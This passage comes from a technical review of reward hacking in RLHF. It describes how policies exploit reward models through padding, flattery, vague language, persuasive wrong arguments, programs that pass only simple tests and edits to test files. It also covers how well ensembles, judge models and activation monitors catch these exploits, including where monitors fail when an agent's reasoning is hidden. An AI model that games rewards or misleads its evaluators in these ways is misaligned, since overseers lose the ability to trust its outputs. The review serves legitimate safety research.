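Even by the gold model's standard, many of the reward model's errors occur among familiar answers. It misjudged about 24% of pairs with supported answers and 42% of pairs with unsupported ones. If one answer in five contained an unsupported token, those answers would account for only about 30% of the mistakes, and if half did, they would account for about 63%. A reward model can also underrate an answer, so not every mistake is an exploit, but training favours the answers it overrates.

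### When several reward models disagree

Another way to detect unfamiliar answers is to train several reward models and compare their scores. The scores should be similar when the preference data determine how good an answer is, but may differ when the models have to extrapolate. Developers can use the average score, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

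*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied how well this works on three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and news summaries that stay faithful to the article. Some ensembles used reward models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, while others used networks pretrained separately from different seeds.

Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data could give very different scores to the answers that optimization produced, so disagreement between them was some evidence of over-optimization. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members were only fine-tuned separately, and both worked better than a single reward model. Separate pretraining probably helped because it led the networks to represent text differently and therefore to score unfamiliar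 answers differently.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploits, because the reward models all made similar errors. The helpfulness policies wrote more of their answers as lists. The Reddit summaries became longer and copied more from the post, while the news summaries became shorter and less specific. None of these changes looks strange in a single answer, since good answers can also contain lists or leave out details.

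Later comparisons are consistent with this. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, Miao and colleagues found that their penalized policy won 59.8% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single standard reward model and lost 10.9%. Against a policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble, it won 45.5% and lost 16.7%. The narrower margin suggests that the ensemble helped but left room for improvement. Dai and colleagues found that most of their comparison methods, which included ensembles of four reward models, still over-optimized. They attribute the ensembles' weakness to reward models that all overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

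### Why shared errors produce no disagreement

The score that reward model i gives to an answer can be split into three parts:

score_i = quality + shared error + individual error_i

The spread of scores across the ensemble reflects only errors that differ between the reward models. If every model overrates an answer by exactly two points, the spread is zero and gives no sign of the error.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they learn from the same preference data. Suppose that annotators choose a flattering answer over an equally useful plain one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate reward model gives flattery a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Every well-trained member of the ensemble learns this bonus. More data of the same kind would make their estimates agree more closely, so the error would become harder to detect.

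Taking the lowest score helps only a little. Suppose four reward models overrate an answer by two points on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest score is typically about 0.5 points below the average, so it still overrates the answer by about 1.5 points.

Averaging reward models also makes shared errors a larger part of the error that remains. If shared and individual errors have equal variance, half of a single model's error variance is shared. Averaging four models cuts the individual part to a quarter of its size, so 80% of the remaining variance is shared. A policy trained on the average score then gets most of its undeserved reward from shared errors, which disagreement between the models cannot reveal.

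The same limit applies when developers use disagreement to find weaknesses in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to search for answers that one reward model scores highly but another does not. They then retrain the reward model with these answers as examples of bad ones. This made the reward model more robust and later policies less prone to exploiting it.

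The search can find exploits that nobody had thought of, which a list of known patterns cannot do. But it needs two reward models that disagree, so it steers away from answers that fool both. It could also mark a good but unusual answer as bad, because disagreement shows only that at least one reward model is wrong.

### How the methods would handle the invented answers

None of these researchers tested the four bad answers to the medical-test question, but the way each method works suggests what would happen:

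| Answer | Distance in the compressed layer | Unsupported tokens | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated filler | Probably flagged | Uncertain | Probably flagged, unless all the models reward length |
| Padding | Flagged if extreme | Probably missed | Missed if all the models reward length |
| Flattery | Unknown | Probably missed | Missed if annotators liked flattery |
| Fluent wrong answer | Probably missed | Probably missed | Missed unless some of the models detect the mistake |

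Filler is the easiest case for the compressed layer to detect because Miao and colleagues' experiments included severe repetition. The token test is less certain to catch it, because repeated phrases are predictable and may count as supported. But the first few repetitions might not count as supported, and a single unsupported token flags the whole answer.

The token test has an advantage over perplexity for the fluent wrong answer because it checks the false "99" on its own instead of averaging over the whole text. If the preference data almost never contained such a number at that point, the test could flag the answer even if the rest of it was ordinary.

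A practical test has to treat very small probabilities as zero, and it is hard to choose the cut-off below which it does so. In the earlier example, the false number had a probability of 1%, so the cut-off would have to be higher than 1% to catch it. If 2% of the tokens in good answers also fell below that cut-off, about 70% of good answers with 60 tokens would contain at least one such token, and the test would flag them all.

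Disagreement might work better if the reward models differ in ability. If one of four models can do the sum and gives the wrong answer a much lower score, the spread will be large, and taking the lowest score would remove most of the undeserved reward. Training four copies of a model that cannot do the sum would not help. Their scores might differ slightly because of small differences in wording, but they would differ in the same way on the correct answer.

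## How closely reward exploits resemble good answers

Reward exploits range from strings of filler to wrong answers that most readers accept. The known biases of current reward models mostly favour text that resembles an ordinary good answer, for example because it has a neat list, sounds confident or agrees with the user. Developers can more easily spot and remove exploits that look nothing like a good answer.

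### Wrong answers that persuade readers

One way to measure how closely an exploit resembles a good answer is to ask people to find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, before and after reward training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

One model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. The other model wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each.

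The researchers trained the QuALITY model twice, with different reward models. They trained one reward model on people's ratings of answers with arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitates the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule agreed with the evaluators (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

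Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, with the passage at hand. They had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on tests of their own. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | Rise, in points | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
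|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives two of these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, the three increases are between 50% and 62%. Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance on QuALITY.

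The trained QuALITY model invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and kept to one line of argument. The starting model also made up evidence, but readers often found it irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Incorrect programs from the trained APPS model could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, including one that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easier to find.

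These outputs look similar to good answers to a reader, but they may be less similar by other measures. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the starting model's, and a detector fitted to the starting model's programs might detect this difference. Wen and colleagues did not test such a detector.

The researchers tested a probe, a small network that classifies a language model's internal activations, on the reward-trained model. It did little better than chance, even with the best of many settings. A similar probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That earlier probe was built from contrasting answers to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI. It is not a novelty detector, so the failure on the reward-trained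 model reveals little about how much that model's programs differ from ordinary ones. The failure does show that a method can detect misbehaviour that researchers trained deliberately but fail on the kind that reward training produces.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being true. The policy received only a short extract, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The original paper does not discuss either restriction, although a table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the passage.

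Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both networks the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they restricted the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but changing the model or prompt also affected accuracy.

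Wen and his co-authors replied to the critique in the version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many developers shorten inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate reviewers who have no time to check long sources. Some human feedback does come from such reviewers, but a reward that cannot depend on the truth is a special case, and their paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

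The critique does not undermine all of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the run with ratings of arguments, or the programming experiment. The APPS setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The evaluators, unlike the reward models, had the passages, so they could have caught the errors they missed. The experiment is still good evidence that a policy trained for reward can write wrong answers that readers accept, though it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training leads to this.

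In the rerun of the original setup, the trained policies also each favored one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. This pattern is visible only across many answers. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so if training raised that share to 98%, a detector that flagged every B would have an AUROC of only about 55%. Over 2,000 answers, however, there would be 190 more Bs than expected from the starting model's rate, an excess of about 13 standard deviations.

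### One wrong word

A false answer can differ from a good one by a single word. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct statement that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false statement scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator would be almost equally likely to prefer either of the first two statements, and would prefer the long false statement to the true one about 54% of the time.

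RM-Bench tests this systematically. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognizing which answer came from a better model. For chat questions, the researchers prompted a model to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For math and code, they sampled many solutions and kept a right one and a wrong one. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

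A pair is Easy if the right answer has the richer style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the wrong answer has the richer style. Guessing would score 50% on all three:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3, 8 billion (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
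| Gemma 2, 9 billion, standard training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| The same, with reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The 2024 Skywork model had the best overall average in the original test. On Hard pairs it scored 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, so style usually affected its scores more than the error did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results with larger and more carefully selected preference data.

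*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the two Gemma results. It describes the V2 series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench, so the best reward models no longer score as poorly as they did in 2024. But the paper's baseline shows that a model trained on older public data can still have these biases.

To reduce the model's reliance on style, they estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to lower the Hard error and raise the Easy error. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while Normal accuracy hardly changed. The retrained model depends less on style but is no better at finding mistakes. When the two answers have the same style, it still prefers the wrong one about three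 times in ten.

The wrong answers in these tests are close to the right ones on simple counts such as length. With Markdown, right and wrong math solutions both average 720 tokens. The favoured style is also GPT-4o's default, since the researchers had to ask it to remove the formatting and shorten the text. A novelty detector fitted to such a model's usual output would be more likely to flag the concise correct answer than the elaborate false one.

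### Length, lists and vague language

Reward models learn some of these preferences from people. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which annotators chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in the data used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

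Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one trait at a time, changing as little else as they could. For each trait, they compared reward models' preferences on 100 pairs of answers with the majority vote of three people. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Across five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

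The larger figure is less worrying because people preferred the lists about as often as the reward models did, so most of those lists probably weren't exploits. The clearest conflicts involved jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In one example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation, while the vague one says that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". Nothing in the vague answer is false, and any language model might write it, so this kind of exploit is close to ordinary text even though people can see that it is worse.

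Correcting a reward model's preference for length can create a new exploit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level math problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and an expanded correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized the expanded answers and sometimes ranked a shorter wrong answer above a longer correct one. A policy trained on such a model might be rewarded for wrong answers of normal length.

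Fein and colleagues also located some biases in the reward models' features. They averaged the features of expanded answers and of concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They could then remove that direction from any answer's feature vector h:

h_new = h − (pᵀh)p

This correction reduced the length bias with little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Similar corrections worked at least partly for biases related to confidence and to an answer's position in a list of options.

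A single direction would help a novelty detector only if ordinary answers vary little along it. Ordinary answers vary a lot in length, so moderate padding could change a Mahalanobis score too little to be noticed amid variation in the other directions, as happens with small differences between images. Padding that makes an answer many times longer could still be detected.

### Agreement and confidence

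Agreeing with a mistaken user need not make an answer unusual at all. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a reward model could rank correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and checked whether the model now preferred the suggested answer:

| Reward model | Prefers a wrong suggestion | Prefers a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
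| Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa, an older model | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. On questions where the best model ranked the right answer first without a suggestion, it still ranks a wrong answer first about a quarter of the time when the user suggests it.

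The favoured wrong answer was already one of the options before the user suggested it. The suggestion changes only how the answer relates to the prompt, so a detector that scores the answer alone cannot detect the change. A detector that also uses the prompt cannot treat agreement alone as a sign of an exploit, because agreeing with a user is normal when the user is right. Fein and colleagues could not remove harmful agreement with a linear correction without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. The reward models apparently represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

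Readers don't reliably object to flattery either. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A policy trained on such judges' choices would be rewarded for flattery more often than one trained on those people's votes.

A confident tone can similarly raise an answer's reward. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers and found that all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out a few words of doubt, which makes its answer look more like a typical confident one.

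Fein and colleagues also looked for a link between reward and probability. For 4,800 answers, they measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with the median of several others:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

Here s is the log-probability per byte of text. The correlation between this quantity and reward had an average magnitude of about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. High reward therefore doesn't strongly indicate whether text is typical of a given model. This is only indirect evidence about exploits, because the answers did not come from policies trained on these rewards, and the subtraction removes any predictability that the models share.

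### Exploits that look nothing like good answers

At the other extreme, some outputs earn a high score although no reader would accept them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarization model that learned to produce barely readable text because its reward was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. The severe repetition in Miao and colleagues' experiments is another example.

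*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an even simpler exploit, in which judge models score very short, meaningless replies as correct. These replies should be easy to detect by length alone. Even the concise math solutions in RM-Bench average about 320 tokens, so a reply of a few words to the same kind of problem would stand out. Length would be less useful for questions where a good answer can be a single number.

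These cases show that even a sophisticated evaluator can make crude mistakes, and that an output can score highly without resembling a good answer. Training can lead to either kind of exploit. Which one a policy finds depends on what it already writes and where the reward is wrong.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that the most common form of reward hacking exploits surface features such as length, politeness and formatting, but they do not count cases. They place fabricated reasoning in a separate class, because a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score. Training then does not favor the proof, even if the policy could write one.

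### Nearness by type of exploit

This table compares the main types on the three measures of nearness. "Measured" means that an experiment tested the comparison or something close to it, and "inferred" means that the entry follows from how the exploit works:

| Exploit | Probability under the reference model | Distance in a reward model's features | Resemblance to a good answer for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
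| Severe repetition | Near per token (measured with GPT-2 on artificial text) | Far in a compressed layer (measured) | Far (inferred) |
| Very short, meaningless reply | Far for most questions (inferred) | Probably far (inferred) | Far (inferred) |
| Padding | Near per token, farther as a whole (inferred) | Far if it is long and irrelevant (measured), near if moderate (inferred) | Noticeable (inferred) |
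| Lists and formatting | Near for modern chat models (inferred) | Near (inferred) | Near, and often preferred (measured) |
| Vague language | Near (inferred) | Unknown | Readable but worse (measured) |
| Flattery or agreement | Near (inferred) | Hard to separate from helpful agreement (measured indirectly) | Near for about half of readers' choices (measured) |
| One wrong word or number | Near (inferred) | Almost the same reward in one example (measured), distance unknown | Near unless the reader checks (inferred) |
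| Persuasive wrong argument | Unknown | Unknown | Near (measured) |
| Program that passes only simple tests | Some change in structure (inferred) | Unknown | Near (measured) |

Most of the measurements for subtle exploits are in the last column. Researchers have studied whether people accept persuasive wrong answers, but have rarely measured how far those answers lie from the reference data. One measurement can't substitute for the other. The APPS programs fooled evaluators despite a visible change in structure, while severe repetition is obvious to a reader even though a language model assigns it high probability.

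### Which exploits survive to be counted

Developers read samples of their models' output and correct the faults they notice, so the remaining exploits should be subtler than those training first produced. Suppose 80 of 100 exploits are obvious and 20 are subtle, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones but accept 65% of the subtle ones. The 65% is the rate for Wen and colleagues' evaluators after the model was trained on ratings of arguments. Then 4 obvious and 13 subtle exploits remain, and the subtle share rises from 20% to 76% even though training produced no new exploits.

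The history of reward models partly fits this account. Developers could easily measure the preference for longer answers, and the newest models have lost it or even prefer shorter ones. Agreement with mistaken users is harder to separate from good behaviour and has persisted. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples designed to remove each bias, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Some subtle exploits also reach users, as with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

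Published examples are biased in the opposite direction and tend to overstate how many exploits are obvious. Researchers can only report exploits that they recognize, and a page of repeated sentences makes a clearer example than a plausible argument with one false step. They find subtle errors mainly where someone can check the answer, which is why Wen and colleagues used tests with known solutions and Fein and colleagues relied mostly on math and factual questions. A similar error in open-ended advice might never be counted.

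Selection of this kind is a reason to expect hidden exploits, but it cannot show how many there are. The argument would be untestable if a lack of visible exploits counted as proof of subtle ones. The argument also assumes that corrections remove only the obvious cases, which the RM-Bench results give reason to doubt. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles rose from 74.7% for the 2024 Skywork model to 85.7% for the 8-billion-parameter V2 model in the table, so better training also removed errors that style could not explain. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is another counterexample, because their policy became more accurate once it had the passage and could earn reward by answering correctly.

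## How detectors that know what to look for perform on labelled exploits

A developer can build a detector to recognize exploits rather than unusual answers by giving it the task, the grading rule, a definition of reward hacking or labelled examples. These detectors catch many exploits that read like ordinary text. They do worse on long transcripts, and almost nobody has tested them on exploits that their instructions and training examples do not cover.

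### Unusual answers and exploits

Bayes' rule shows what the extra information adds. For an answer x:

odds that x is an exploit = (share of exploits / share of other answers) × p(x | exploit) / p(x | other)

A novelty detector has only reference data, so it can estimate only p(x | other), the probability of an answer x among ordinary answers. A detector built to recognize exploits also has information about p(x | exploit), the probability of x among exploits.

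Suppose that 2% of ordinary answers and 40% of flattering exploits open by praising the user's insight. At that rate among ordinary answers, the opening is hardly novel, but it is 20 times as common among the exploits. If 1% of all answers are flattering exploits, an answer with this opening has about a 17% chance of being one.

A judge model, a language model that grades outputs, can also compare the answer with the task. If it calculates 1% of 99,900, it will find that the "99" in the medical-test answer is wrong, however ordinary the text looks. It still has to classify the error as an exploit or a mistake.

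### Six judge models

The main test in *RH-Detect* uses 5,021 open-ended items from six of its eleven datasets, which hold 92,761 rows in total. Each item is a prompt with a model's response, either a single answer or a transcript of an agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). Six judge models received a general definition of reward hacking and estimated the probability that each response was an exploit. They received no labelled examples or information about which dataset an item came from.

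| Judge model | AUROC, all items pooled | AUROC, average over sources | Ordinary items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2 | 94.3 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0 | 95.1 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five sources only) | 96.0 | 93.8 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6 | 93.3 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0 | 89.1 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7 | 85.7 | 35.3% |

The pooled figure can overstate a judge's performance, because it includes comparisons between an obvious exploit from one source and an obviously honest answer from another. The average over sources avoids this. Running one judge over all the items cost less than $5, so these scores do not measure what stronger, more expensive models could do.

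Gemini's 93.4% accuracy and low false-alarm rate imply that it caught about 89% of the exploits. If 100 of 10,000 answers were exploits, it would catch 89 and flag 218 honest answers, so about two in seven flags would be correct.

The most relevant category for subtle exploits is style gaming, in which a model adds length, formatting or favoured words to raise its score. Qwen and Gemini classified about 95% of the 2,261 items in this category correctly. In one example, a grader scores a recommendation letter partly by counting positive words, and the model fills the letter with superlatives. Real recommendation letters are also full of superlatives, so a novelty detector might not flag this one. A judge that has the scoring rule can connect the superlatives to the score, so it can detect the exploit even though the letter resembles ordinary text.

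### Why the test may be too easy

The prompts in School of Reward Hacks, which supplies two-fifths of the items, state the scoring rule. Developers who train against a reward model have no such rule to show the judge. Nobody wrote down that the reward model favours long answers, so the judge would have to infer why an answer is long. The 95% figure is therefore probably too high for padding that arises in ordinary reward training.

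Most of the exploits are also artificial. In four of the six sources, which supply 85% of the items, researchers prompted models to produce the responses. Only one source, with 334 items, consists entirely of responses from a model that nobody had told to cheat. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors trained on prompted exploits often failed on exploits that arose during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

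The open-ended items also leave out important exploits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy appears only in multiple-choice questions, so the judges never had to recognize anything like the flattering answer about the medical test. The fluent wrong answer doesn't clearly fit any of the benchmark's six categories. Of the invented exploits, padding has the closest counterparts in the benchmark.

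### Long transcripts

Two of the sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four strongest judges that covered every source were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on them:

| Judge model | Accuracy, other four sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
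| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-5 Nano appears to be an exception, but its accuracy rose on these transcripts because it raised far fewer false alarms. The share of exploits it caught still fell by 15.3 points, compared with 24.7 to 28.4 points for the other four judges. Length may not be the cause, since the two groups of sources also differ in their tasks, types of exploit and methods of labelling.

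Judges' performance also depends on whether the transcript includes the model's written reasoning. On 800 items, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 97.7% to 95.0%. A smaller Qwen model's AUROC rose from 77.9% to 84.9% without it, on a larger set.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits by agents working at the command line, shows a larger drop in detection when the judge can't see the agent's reasoning. With the full reasoning, a judge had an AUROC of 97% and caught 82% of exploits at a 5% false-alarm rate. With only the actions and their results, AUROC fell to 92% and the share caught fell to 44%. When the reasoning was less explicit, detection fell most for the exploits that most resembled legitimate work. Exploits close to ordinary behaviour are therefore harder to catch, even for a judge told what to look for.

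### Training on labelled examples

*RH-Detect* also reports whether labelled examples help a detector with material from a new source. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response was an exploit. They trained it on five sources, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each source had served as the test:

| Source left out of training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
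|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles) | 96.9 | 99.9 | +3.0 |
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 74.5 | 98.4 | +23.9 |
| Matonski (computing problems) | 97.7 | 98.2 | +0.5 |
| MALT | 88.1 | 93.7 | +5.6 |
| TRACE | 71.6 | 74.2 | +2.6 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 86.9 | 72.9 | −14.0 |
| Average | 85.9 | 89.5 | +3.6 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but the average depends heavily on Jozdien. Without it, AUROC fell by about half a point on average across the remaining five sources. The trained detector also became more confident in some of its errors.

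Changing the format hurt performance more. A detector trained on open-ended items had an AUROC of 99.7% on new items of the same kind but 44.5% on multiple-choice items, below the untrained model's 58.7%. Training on multiple-choice items instead gave 99.9% on that format and 49.2% on open-ended items. The detectors had apparently learned features of the examples that have little to do with reward hacking in general. A developer who tested a detector only on familiar sources could easily overestimate how well it works.

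### Judging transcripts side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic transcripts of coding work. It includes 249 honest transcripts and covers 54 types of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

The researchers gave judge models either one transcript at a time or groups of five or ten. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of exploits caught:

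F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper calculates F1 separately for exploits and honest transcripts, then averages the two. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups of transcripts. By the paper's own definition, the 63% is an averaged F1 score, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of exploits found.

A judge can score 45% on single transcripts, below the 50% or so that random guessing would score, because it is too cautious. For example, a judge that raised no false alarms but caught only one exploit in eight would score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern as a judge, since all its flags were correct but it missed most of the exploits. A lower threshold for flagging might have helped.

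Side-by-side judging combines the search for exploits with a kind of novelty detection, because the honest transcripts in a group serve as reference data. The judges did better as the honest share of a group rose from 25% to 90%, so the method suits a developer whose model rarely cheats. It is less helpful late in training, when the same exploit may have spread to most of the answers, leaving few honest ones for comparison.

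Part of the gain might come from the instructions. The published prompt tells the judge to compare transcripts and find outliers, which makes little sense for a single transcript. If the researchers also used that prompt for single transcripts, the 45% may understate how well a judge can do with one.

Judges were much better at identifying mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, than exploits that depend on the purpose of the task. Scores for naming the right type ranged from about 60% to 95% for mechanical exploits and from 0% to 40% for types such as style manipulation and misuse of tools. Accuracy on style gaming in *RH-Detect* was 95%, but that measured flagging an exploit, which is easier than naming its type, and the scoring rules stated in School of Reward Hacks probably also helped. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often dismissed poor-quality solutions as ordinary bad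 engineering, even when prompted more directly.

### Reading activations during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that works while the model is still writing, whereas judges usually read a finished response (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*). They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They trained the "control" adapter on general instruction data and the "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks.

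The monitor processes the activations in each of the model's last four layers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a list of features with only a few active at once, turns them into 8,000 features. The researchers then reduce these to their main directions of variation and train a linear classifier to tell which adapter produced them. The classifier gives a probability p for every token t and layer ℓ, and the monitor averages them over T tokens and L layers:

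P(hack) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ (1/T) Σ_t p(t, ℓ)

It flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers also tested adapters trained on mixtures of ordinary and exploit examples, which the monitor had not encountered. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers:

| Exploit examples in the adapter's training data | F1, Falcon | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.7 | 76.0 | 89.7 |
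| 10% | 86.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| 50% | 90.3 | 94.6 | 86.8 |
| 90% | 86.8 | 94.1 | 86.2 |
| 100% | 90.3 | 96.1 | 78.4 |

All three models scored 100% with the control adapter. The other scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many answers GPT-4o labelled as exploits. If GPT-4o labelled 80% of an adapter's answers that way, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 89% for exploits.

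The training labels are a bigger problem. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels identify which version of the model wrote the text, not whether a particular response was an exploit. The monitor might therefore have learned to recognize the effects of fine-tuning on School of Reward Hacks. Success on deliberately trained behaviour may not carry over to other behaviour, as Wen and colleagues found with the sleeper-agent probe.

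Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 transcripts of one 8-billion-parameter model solving programming problems and had a judge model label attempts to cheat. Their monitor combines the model's activations with simple features of its final code and tests. It distinguished cheating attempts from honest attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 99.7%, and none of the test problems had appeared in training.

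Performance depended heavily on how failed exploits were labelled. When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits had an AUROC of 13.3% to 65.0% for detecting cheating attempts, because failed attempts were labelled as ordinary in their training data. Monitors trained on all attempts scored 96.2% to 99.8%.

This is strong evidence that a detector can work well on a known type of exploit. It is weaker evidence about subtle exploits, because 98.2% of the cheating attempts in the editable-test part of the test data changed the tests, which is easy to check. The monitor kept working when the researchers used it to penalize cheating during training. With strong penalties, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and honest, correct solutions remained.

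### Telling an exploit from a mistake

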